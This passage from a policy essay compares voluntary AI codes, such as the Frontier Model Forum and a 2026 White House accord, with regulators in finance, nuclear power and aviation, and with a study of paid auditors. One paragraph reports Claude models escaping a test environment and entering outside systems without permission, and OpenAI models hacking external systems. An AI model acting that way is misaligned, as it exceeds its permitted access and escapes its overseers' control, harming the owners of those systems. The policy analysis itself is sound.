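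The Forum has produced a good deal of guidance for its size, with revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. By the end of July 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge and securing AI agents. A fund that the Forum supports has given more than $9 million to outside researchers. One grant helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure whether a model can help to solve practical problems in virus laboratories. Another non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund until it announced in 2025 that it was closing and the Forum took over, so the companies' association now manages money meant partly for independent tests of its members' products.

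Members also agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards. A shared reputation should encourage such exchanges, because an attack that works on one company's model may work on another's.

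The exchange is confidential, however, so the public cannot learn from it which company has a problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that sharing information and reporting incidents are distinct tools and that confusing them would make both work badly. Forum slides for a government workshop the same month define incident reporting as formal notice to a designated authority. The distinction is sound, since companies would share less if every message might reach a regulator. But the Forum runs only the confidential system, and only a legislature or a much stronger code could require members to report to the government as well.

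The Forum requires applicants to show that they can build frontier models, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* adds that they must publicly acknowledge the risks of these models. These conditions give the Forum some control over who joins, but its three tasks do not include auditing members or penalising them afterwards. If the six companies paid equal fees, expelling one would also cost the Forum about $500,000 a year, a sixth of its revenue.

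The Forum has so few members that it resembles the six-firm example above more than the 180-firm chemical association. Each company has good reason to fear a disaster at another and may take precautions even without a penalty. But unlike the reactor operators, the members compete to release better models quickly, and a scandal at a developer outside the Forum would hurt them too. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer has a seat on the board.

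### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) more clearly aims to promote technology. This US non-profit brings together hospitals, start-ups, and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google to agree on good practice, so that doctors will trust and adopt medical AI. By 2025 it had about 3,000 member organisations.

In December 2023 several of its leaders, with two federal health officials, proposed a national network of assurance laboratories. A laboratory would test a company's AI model on patient data from hospitals that had not helped build it, and publish how well the model worked for different groups of patients. Such tests would be useful because a model that performs well in one hospital often does worse in another, and a small clinic cannot test it alone.

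Critics, including Republican members of Congress, objected that the laboratories would probably belong to large hospitals and technology companies that were developing AI themselves. A start-up might have to pay a competitor to grade its product and give that competitor its commercial secrets. CHAI responded in October 2024 with a draft certification scheme that required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers and protect developers' intellectual property. Disclosure helps buyers judge a test result, but a laboratory would still have a reason to mark down a rival, or to grade generously if it depends on repeat business.

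CHAI has since put more effort into voluntary tools. Its model card is a standard summary of what a product is for, what data its developer used and where it performs poorly. In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance is also voluntary, but the Joint Commission could eventually make it a requirement for accreditation. Hospitals rely on accreditation to receive payments from Medicare, the government's insurance scheme for older people, so the Joint Commission would then have a penalty that CHAI lacks.

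| Test | Responsible Care in the 1990s | NASD before 1996 | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Activities, not results | Yes | Yes | Partly: technical guidance, not binding limits | Partly: a standard form, no minimum performance |
| Covers the risky cases | Members only, but most of the industry's output | Yes | Brokers, but not independent investment advisers | Six developers; mainly weapons and cyber risks | Whoever chooses to take part |
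| Independently checked | No | Weakly: dealers controlled many committees | Yes, by its own staff under federal supervision | No | Only if a developer pays a tester |
| Backed by a penalty | Expulsion, never used | Yes, but seldom used against dealers | Fines, bans and expulsion | No | No, unless accreditors adopt the guidance |
| Tightened after failure | Yes, after more than ten years | Only under federal pressure | Yes, after the Stanford fraud | New guidance, but no public case of failure to judge by | Too early to judge |

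Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a frontier AI body modelled on FINRA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies can copy FINRA's rulebook, hearings and public records by themselves, but not the law that obliges brokers to join. Without such a law, a developer facing a heavy fine could resign.

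## Voluntary codes in place of law: frontier AI in the United States

No federal law requires American frontier AI developers to join a body like FINRA. Instead, they have made promises to the White House, first in July 2023 and again in September 2026. Such promises can protect the public while legislators debate a bill, but they can also lead legislators to believe a law is no longer needed.

### How a pledge can forestall a law

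John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) modelled this problem in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, people who want a law must organise, learn the subject and lobby, and they will do so only if the law is worth the effort to them. An industry that expects such a campaign can prevent it by voluntarily improving just enough that campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose a safety law would be worth 100 to the public, and it would cost 30 to campaign for it successfully. A voluntary pledge worth slightly more than 70 would stop the campaign. The public ends up with about 70 either way, while the companies avoid both the stricter law and the cost of fighting it. Maxwell and colleagues found conditions under which such voluntary action leaves nobody worse off, once the political spending each side avoids is counted.

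The public still gains from a pledge that does not reduce what people could win by campaigning, because the threat of a campaign forces companies to make a decent offer. If legislators take the pledge as a sign that the problem is solved and will pass only a law worth 60, a campaign would gain the public just 30. Companies can then head off a campaign with a pledge worth little more than 30, which leaves the public about 40 worse off than if nobody had pledged anything.

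Companies also have to keep the promise. A pledge that looks worth 70 but delivers 40 will stop the campaign just as well, at least until people find out. Companies can also offer less when the campaign is less likely to succeed. If it has only an even chance, its expected gain is 20 (half of 100, minus 30), so an offer of about 20 is enough. A weak pledge may therefore mean that a law was unlikely.

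Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as an indirect measure of the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more where the threat grew. Places with many conservationists may differ in other ways, but the result fits the record of Responsible Care, whose members made slower progress on pollution under a code with no real threat behind it.

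### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made the first set of promises, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Nine more joined over the following year. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts. The last of the eight commitments was to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, so the safety pledge also contained some promotion.

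President Biden's staff presented the pledge as a stopgap and promised to pursue bipartisan legislation. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, described the commitments as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for laws. One sceptic told them that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk". Congress passed no general law on frontier AI. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the voluntary pledge outlasted the binding rule.

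In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

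These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its model weights well could still score zero if it doesn't disclose how, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Two years after the pledge, outsiders could not tell how far most of the companies had kept it. The commitments also suited some signatories badly, since several mainly built products on other companies' models. Wang and colleagues concluded that commitments should be more precise, account for the different companies involved in making an AI product, and come with disclosures that outsiders can verify.

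### From voluntary access to a stalled order

In March 2026 the White House (2026) proposed a national framework for AI legislation that would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws. Some states already had such laws. Since January, for example, California had required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

A June executive order then set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine powerful models before release. Officials designed the scheme with AI companies, but the government was also using older powers much more forcefully. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), export controls that month blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its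 Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected that these measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

The companies had learned that a government with no AI law could still stop a product at short notice. Unlike the threat in Maxwell and colleagues' model, this one came from officials rather than voters and was hard to predict. It gave developers a reason to want some regulation, if only to know the rules in advance.

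In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in which independent technical experts would review models under federal oversight. AI companies would fund it, and it would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all praised the plan. Agreement among rivals could mean that the plan was workable or that none of them expected it to burden their companies much.

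Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop a similar proposal inside the administration, for an independent regulator reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Claims Journal reported that officials hoped to satisfy both Wall Street, which feared AI-assisted cyberattacks, and Silicon Valley, which disliked inconsistent decisions. They sped up the work after Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, drew the opposite lesson from the Chinese model. He blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through efforts to require government approval of models.

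The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models, but the order stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even if Trump had signed it, the order probably could not have given the new body FINRA's main source of power, a statute that keeps non-members out of the securities business.

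### The Accord and its two names

Pressure grew over the summer. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and OpenAI and Meta reported incidents of their own. In a September poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said that slowing AI development would be good.

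On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary agreement at the White House with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Journalists have used two names for it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* give its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

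The two names refer to the same text. The date, the signatories, the four layers of controls and a sentence about possibly writing the measures into law all match. The text fills one page, with the signatures on a second.

The first layer is a set of internal controls to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, and the fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

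| Clause | Specific | Covers the risky cases | Independently checked | Backed by a penalty | Tightened after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Partly: names dangers, sets no limits | Training as well as release, but few kinds of harm | By the external auditor | No | Yes: the hacking clause follows the summer's incidents |
| Internal checking team | Partly: no size, powers or deadlines | Same as the controls | No | No | The team must see that problems are fixed |
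| External auditor | Largely: a company either has one or does not | Only the controls that the company has | Yes, but the company chooses the auditor | No | No duty to change auditors or standards |
| Board committee | Largely | Whatever the reports include | Partly: directors still answer to shareholders | No | The committee must see that problems are fixed |
| Regular meetings | No: no dates or minimum standard | Six signatories | No | No | Meant for updating standards |
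| Possible future law | No: codifying the steps "may make sense" | Could reach every developer | Depends on the law | Only if Congress acts | Depends on the law |

The external auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. A developer could set a lax threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, apply it faithfully and receive a clean report. Singapore's AI Verify has the same gap.

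The Accord also sends auditors' findings to the board committee without requiring publication, whereas the 2023 commitments included publicly reporting flaws and risks. Researchers therefore could not repeat Wang and colleagues' exercise on the new promises unless companies volunteered the evidence. The Accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments in this respect, although the audit and the board committee are real additions.

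A board committee helps most when executives ignore warnings. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee that heard directly from the safety team might have intervened. But the text does not define independence, and at Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board.

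Coverage is also incomplete. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and neither did any Chinese developer. xAI signed without being a Forum member. The text covers fewer dangers than the EU Code of Practice, which also includes manipulation and nuclear and radiological weapons.

Trump described the Accord as "morally binding". He told reporters that companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but no clause gives one signatory access to another's audits. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, called the commitments voluntary.

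Voluntary codes may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and it has used this power when companies broke public promises. A company that advertised its compliance with a code requiring an audit but never hired an auditor would be vulnerable. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, which is one practical reason to prefer specific clauses.

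### Data centres at the same event

At the event, Trump restated his support for a rapid expansion of data centres, which many communities oppose because of their effects on electricity supplies and bills. Asked whether this could hurt Republicans in the November elections, he said that the companies would work to make communities "happy", according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). He later told reporters that the companies would make "massive contributions" to those communities. Trump was therefore promoting the industry on the same afternoon that he put his name to its conduct rules, beside the same executives.

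Some of those executives also had financial ties to Trump's movement. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. This doesn't show that donations softened the Accord. Amodei, whom Trump's supporters regard as an opponent, signed the same text as Brockman, and Trump had pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules anyway.

### The task force and the December promise

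On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its stated purpose is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology and to protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Those two aims would make it a dual-role body if it began to write or apply conduct rules. Trump has not said what powers it has (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

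Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capital partner who runs the government's personnel office. Ferguson is the only one whose main job is protecting consumers. Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

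In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicts that Clayton will give the six companies implicit approval to create a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Clayton oversaw one such organization, FINRA, when he chaired the SEC. Nguyen expects the task force to then offer voluntary guidance, judge whether the government needs enforcement powers, and assess whether the SRO's work could harm America's position against China. If Nguyen is right, the officials responsible for protecting the public would also have to consider how much each safety standard might reduce American competitiveness.

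Nguyen warns that nobody will trust the companies if they alone decide what safety means. He thinks that, left to themselves, they would measure how far AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyber, biological and chemical work, and how controllable it is. The Accord's first layer covers much the same topics. He thinks security officials would add leaks of classified insights, and civil society groups would add child safety and invasions of privacy. He suggests that a national laboratory and a technology policy organisation should bring these concerns to the SRO, and that anyone whose advice the SRO rejects should be able to object publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

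The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies have since accepted one. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published on 4 December by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the White House announced that the companies had committed to minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027 and to hiring an external auditor to verify that their models are safe. A date makes the promise easier to check. The auditor's task would also be broader than under the Accord, because verifying that a model is safe goes beyond verifying that a company's controls work as intended. That difference could be the result of paraphrasing, so the standards themselves will matter more. It is unclear whether the FINRA-style authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning would write them.

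### Whether the Accord makes a law less likely

In Maxwell and colleagues' terms, the Accord harms the public if it reduces the chance of a good law by more than its benefits justify. Suppose, for illustration, that a law would be worth 100, the Accord is worth 20, and Congress had a 30% chance of passing the law without the Accord. The expected value without the Accord is then 30. With the Accord, the public gets 100 if the law passes and 20 if it doesn't, so it gains overall as long as the chance of a law stays above 12.5%. If companies keep only half of their promises, so that the Accord is worth 10, the chance must stay above about 22%.

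| Chance of a law after the Accord | Value if companies keep all their promises | Value if they keep half |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44 | 37 |
| 20% | 36 | 28 |
| 10% | 28 | 19 |

The risk that the pledge will forestall a law is more worrying if the pledge is worth little or the law is quite likely. Sacks's response is consistent with forestalling: he declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Duball concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. But the White House's March framework had already ruled out a new regulator, and the draft order for an SRO stalled before the Accord existed, so the Accord can't have caused either. Members of Congress have continued to introduce bills. The signatories also accepted in writing that laws may be appropriate later, which will make it a little harder for them to argue that the four layers are impractical.

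Many companies want one national set of rules, and only Congress can override state laws such as California's. These companies therefore still have a reason to seek a federal law, even if they are happy with the voluntary one-page pledge.

### The argument over an AI SRO

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, uses this incentive to argue for a self-regulatory organization (SRO). He suggests a bargain in which developers get uniform rules and help write them, while safety advocates get binding rules. Congress would require every developer above a certain size to join and would create an agency to supervise the SRO.

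His main argument is that competition defeats voluntary promises. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. In the earlier example of the six-firm association, each firm came out about $300,000 ahead by taking a precaution. If the precaution also delayed a firm's product and cost it $1 million in business lost to faster rivals, the firm would skip it. A rule that delayed all six equally would remove that loss.

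Thomas also argues that an SRO could keep up with the technology. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them, while larger revisions often take a few months. In his example, a model scores above a set limit on a test of biological risk. The SRO would require further tests before release and could suspend the model if the company skipped them. If the SRO did nothing, the supervising agency could sue.

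He finds the alternatives weaker. A developer has little reason to fear being sued over a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. Insurers can't fill the gap, since the pool that covers American nuclear plants offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner. A California bill, SB 813, would license private bodies to verify AI companies, but the companies could choose not to take part.

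Thomas accepts that an SRO with perhaps a dozen powerful members could serve them rather than the public. He replies that companies already have private influence through lobbying, that outsiders could watch a dozen firms more closely than FINRA's 3,000, and that AI companies could learn from past scandals such as Nasdaq dealers' avoidance of odd-eighth quotes. But two economists uncovered that scandal by studying published prices, and outsiders have no comparable data on tests of unreleased models. An AI SRO could therefore fail for longer before anyone noticed, unless the law made it publish test results.

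Amodei wants a regulator that can block releases. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start" and told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". His position is closer to Thomas's than the labels suggest, because Thomas's SRO could also stop a model. They differ over whether a government body or one that the companies help to run makes the first decision. Anthropic's complaint about the June export controls was about whether the measures were proportionate to the problem, which is consistent with Amodei's view.

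Others reject self-regulation as the main safeguard. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, who led cable and wireless trade associations for years before chairing the Federal Communications Commission, stresses the need to make AI companies decide in the public interest. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official who dealt with financial institutions, also argued against relying on self-regulation in a September 2026 piece for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, failed to stop Allen Stanford's fraud, which supports their view, although the SEC, a government regulator, also missed it for years.

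The libertarian Cato Institute was more welcoming. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the September text in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but added that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Hassabis's July plan is a middle position between those of the critics and the companies. It would put independent experts in charge of reviewing models, under federal oversight, whereas the Accord lets each developer choose its own auditors. The January standards will give an early indication of how much of this the companies will accept without a law. One useful sign would be a requirement that at least one developer does not already meet.

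## Separating promotion from rule-making

Every plan for supervising American AI developers needs a lead public body, and most of the lawmakers who have drafted one would put that body in the Commerce Department, which exists to help business. Governments have previously separated promotion from regulation or reduced a regulator's duty to promote its industry. Congress split the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and narrowed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) duty to promote aviation in 1996, and Japan moved nuclear safety out of its industry ministry in 2012. Since 2024, the United States has moved in the opposite direction on nuclear power by requiring its safety regulator to consider the benefits of new reactors.

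### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting a private nuclear power industry and protecting the public from it. These duties conflicted in 1956, when a group of companies applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor on Lake Erie near Detroit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, warned the AEC that too little was known to be confident the reactor would be safe there. The AEC withheld the panel's letter from the public and issued a construction permit. Congress then wrote the panel into law and required it to publish its advice. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, but no one was harmed.

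In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to separate regulation from promotion internally by giving its regulators their own director, who reported directly to the five commissioners. But the commissioners were still responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and the division that developed reactors still controlled the money for safety research. In the early 1970s small tests in Idaho raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheated core, and scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that its cooling rules were too lenient.

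These disputes damaged the AEC, but the oil crisis of 1973 led to its abolition. President Nixon wanted a single agency for energy research, and the AEC's laboratories were the obvious core for it. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 moved them to a new development agency, now part of the Department of Energy, and gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

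The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff and rules, so little changed at first. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators cut back the cooling water. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that some of the AEC's promotional outlook survived in the NRC. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the cooling water, but the NRC did not make sure that other plants learned of it. Stricter rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans followed the Three Mile Island accident, probably because of it.

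Even decades later, when it had no duty to promote nuclear power, the NRC could still put a company's costs ahead of safety. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor for an inspection, then let the owner wait until February 2002. Workers found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a liner less than a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

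### The Federal Aviation Administration

A 1958 law required the FAA both to make flying safe and to encourage civil aviation. In 1988, after a fire on an airliner, crash investigators asked it to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in a common type of sealed cargo hold. The FAA declined in 1993 because it had decided that the cost would exceed the benefit. On 11 May 1996, oxygen canisters fed a fire in such a hold on ValuJet Flight 592, which crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. The FAA's duty to promote aviation may have influenced the 1993 decision, but a regulator responsible only for safety also has to weigh costs.

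That October, Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed some promotional wording from its mandate. The reform was shallow. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to correct a public perception of conflict, not to change the FAA's organisation or functions. Another clause still requires the head of the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

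The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 staff. The MAX had new software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know this when they approved the plane.

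Faulty sensor readings set off the software before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. Between the crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

When Congress removed a few promotional words from the FAA's mandate in 1996, it left in place the system that later failed, in which Boeing employees do certification work on the agency's behalf. Congress also pushed the FAA to delegate more, including in a law signed three weeks before the first 737 MAX crash. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who act for it and forbade managers to interfere with them. The FAA also took over the final certification of each new MAX, and began returning some of that work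 to Boeing in September 2025.

### Japan's nuclear safety agency

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) opened in 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also expanding nuclear power. Officials moved between NISA and the ministry's promotion side. In 2007 an International Atomic Energy Agency team concluded that NISA was in practice independent of the ministry's energy arm and suggested that the law make this clearer. That same year, NISA asked a power company to have residents ask friendly questions at a public meeting about nuclear fuel. The request became known only in 2011. Reviewers who study an agency's legal powers can easily miss such requests.

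On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry found that NISA and the plant's owner, Tepco, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA had not made Tepco act. The inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco.

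In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners are appointed with parliament's consent. It is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions, and in principle its staff may not move back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The law also let it apply new standards to existing reactors, which therefore stayed shut until they met them. By the end of 2025 only 14 of Japan's 33 operable reactors had restarted. The authority barred Tepco from operating its largest plant from 2021 to 2023 over security failures. In 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because there might be an active fault under the reactor.

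Of the three cases, Japan shows the clearest signs of greater rigour, but it had just had the worst accident. The country also burned more imported fuel while its reactors were idle, and the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the rise in electricity prices caused additional deaths in very cold weather, because people heated their homes less. The new regulator is only partly responsible for these effects, because courts and local governors kept some reactors shut as well.

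The separation has also weakened over time. In 2022 the authority's staff met industry ministry officials privately about letting reactors run beyond 60 years, before the commissioners had discussed it. The commissioners approved the change in February 2023 by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that it did nothing to improve safety.

### Giving a regulator back its interest in growth

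Opponents of the NRC argue that separation made it too cautious. In Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, President Trump complained that the NRC had authorised only a fraction of the number of reactors since 1978 that the country had approved before then. But many utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s as demand for electricity slowed and building costs rose, so the NRC's caution can explain only part of the decline.

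Congress had already required the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to adopt a mission statement under which its regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. The executive order went further, requiring the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Trump also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

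The NRC is now deciding faster. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned Wyoming reactor, which took 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. Its rewriting of the rules, however, is behind schedule. The order set deadlines of February 2026 for proposals and November for final rules, but the largest proposal appeared only in July. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the 553-page document as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

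The NRC has finished some smaller changes:

- Applicants may use test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tried out, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). They must still meet every NRC requirement and identify differences between the tested reactor and the commercial one.
- Most contested licensing hearings should end within about a year and the simplest within six months (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). Hearings will start before NRC staff have finished their technical review, which saves months but means that opponents may have to argue without seeing the staff's conclusions.
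- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning about Fermi 1 the AEC concealed, will concentrate on novel designs and significant safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support of the change.

None of these changes lowers a safety standard, but the committee's narrower role reduces independent checking, the part of the job that the multitask model predicts an agency will neglect. Still, repeatedly reviewing a familiar design may be a poor use of the committee's limited time. The change in the NRC's language is clearer. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, described the hearing rule as enabling the "deployment and expansion" of nuclear technologies, whereas a pure safety regulator would have no view on whether they should expand.

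It will take decades to learn whether the new approach is less safe. Suppose the chance of a serious accident doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 per reactor each year. With 95 reactors, the chance of at least one accident in ten years would rise from about 9% to about 17%. Ten years without an accident would still be the most likely result. People who want an earlier warning will have to look at how often the NRC refuses applications and overrules its experts, and how much it still inspects.

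### Changing who chooses and pays the checker

Boeing employees checked Boeing's planes for the FAA, and breaking up the FAA would not have changed who paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. Factories could look for lenient auditors, and auditors knew that leniency brought in business. Factories that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, less than it usually cost to collect and analyse the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

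The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues assigned 233 of them at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to measure 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
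- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings met the legal limit. The engineers found that only about 56% did. Many false readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement.

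Pollution also fell. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had been unable or unwilling to punish anyone.

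Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. They think the changes depend on each other. For example, without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency even if engineers might check their work. Gujarat's regulator is a pollution board with no duty to promote industry, so the experiment is evidence about paid checkers but does not show whether an agency that both promotes and regulates industry would use honest reports. The extra pay was only about $420 per audit, and money raised for the study covered it.

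The result is directly relevant to AI audits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and developers could pay them, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". This condition removes the most obvious incentive to report favorable results, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

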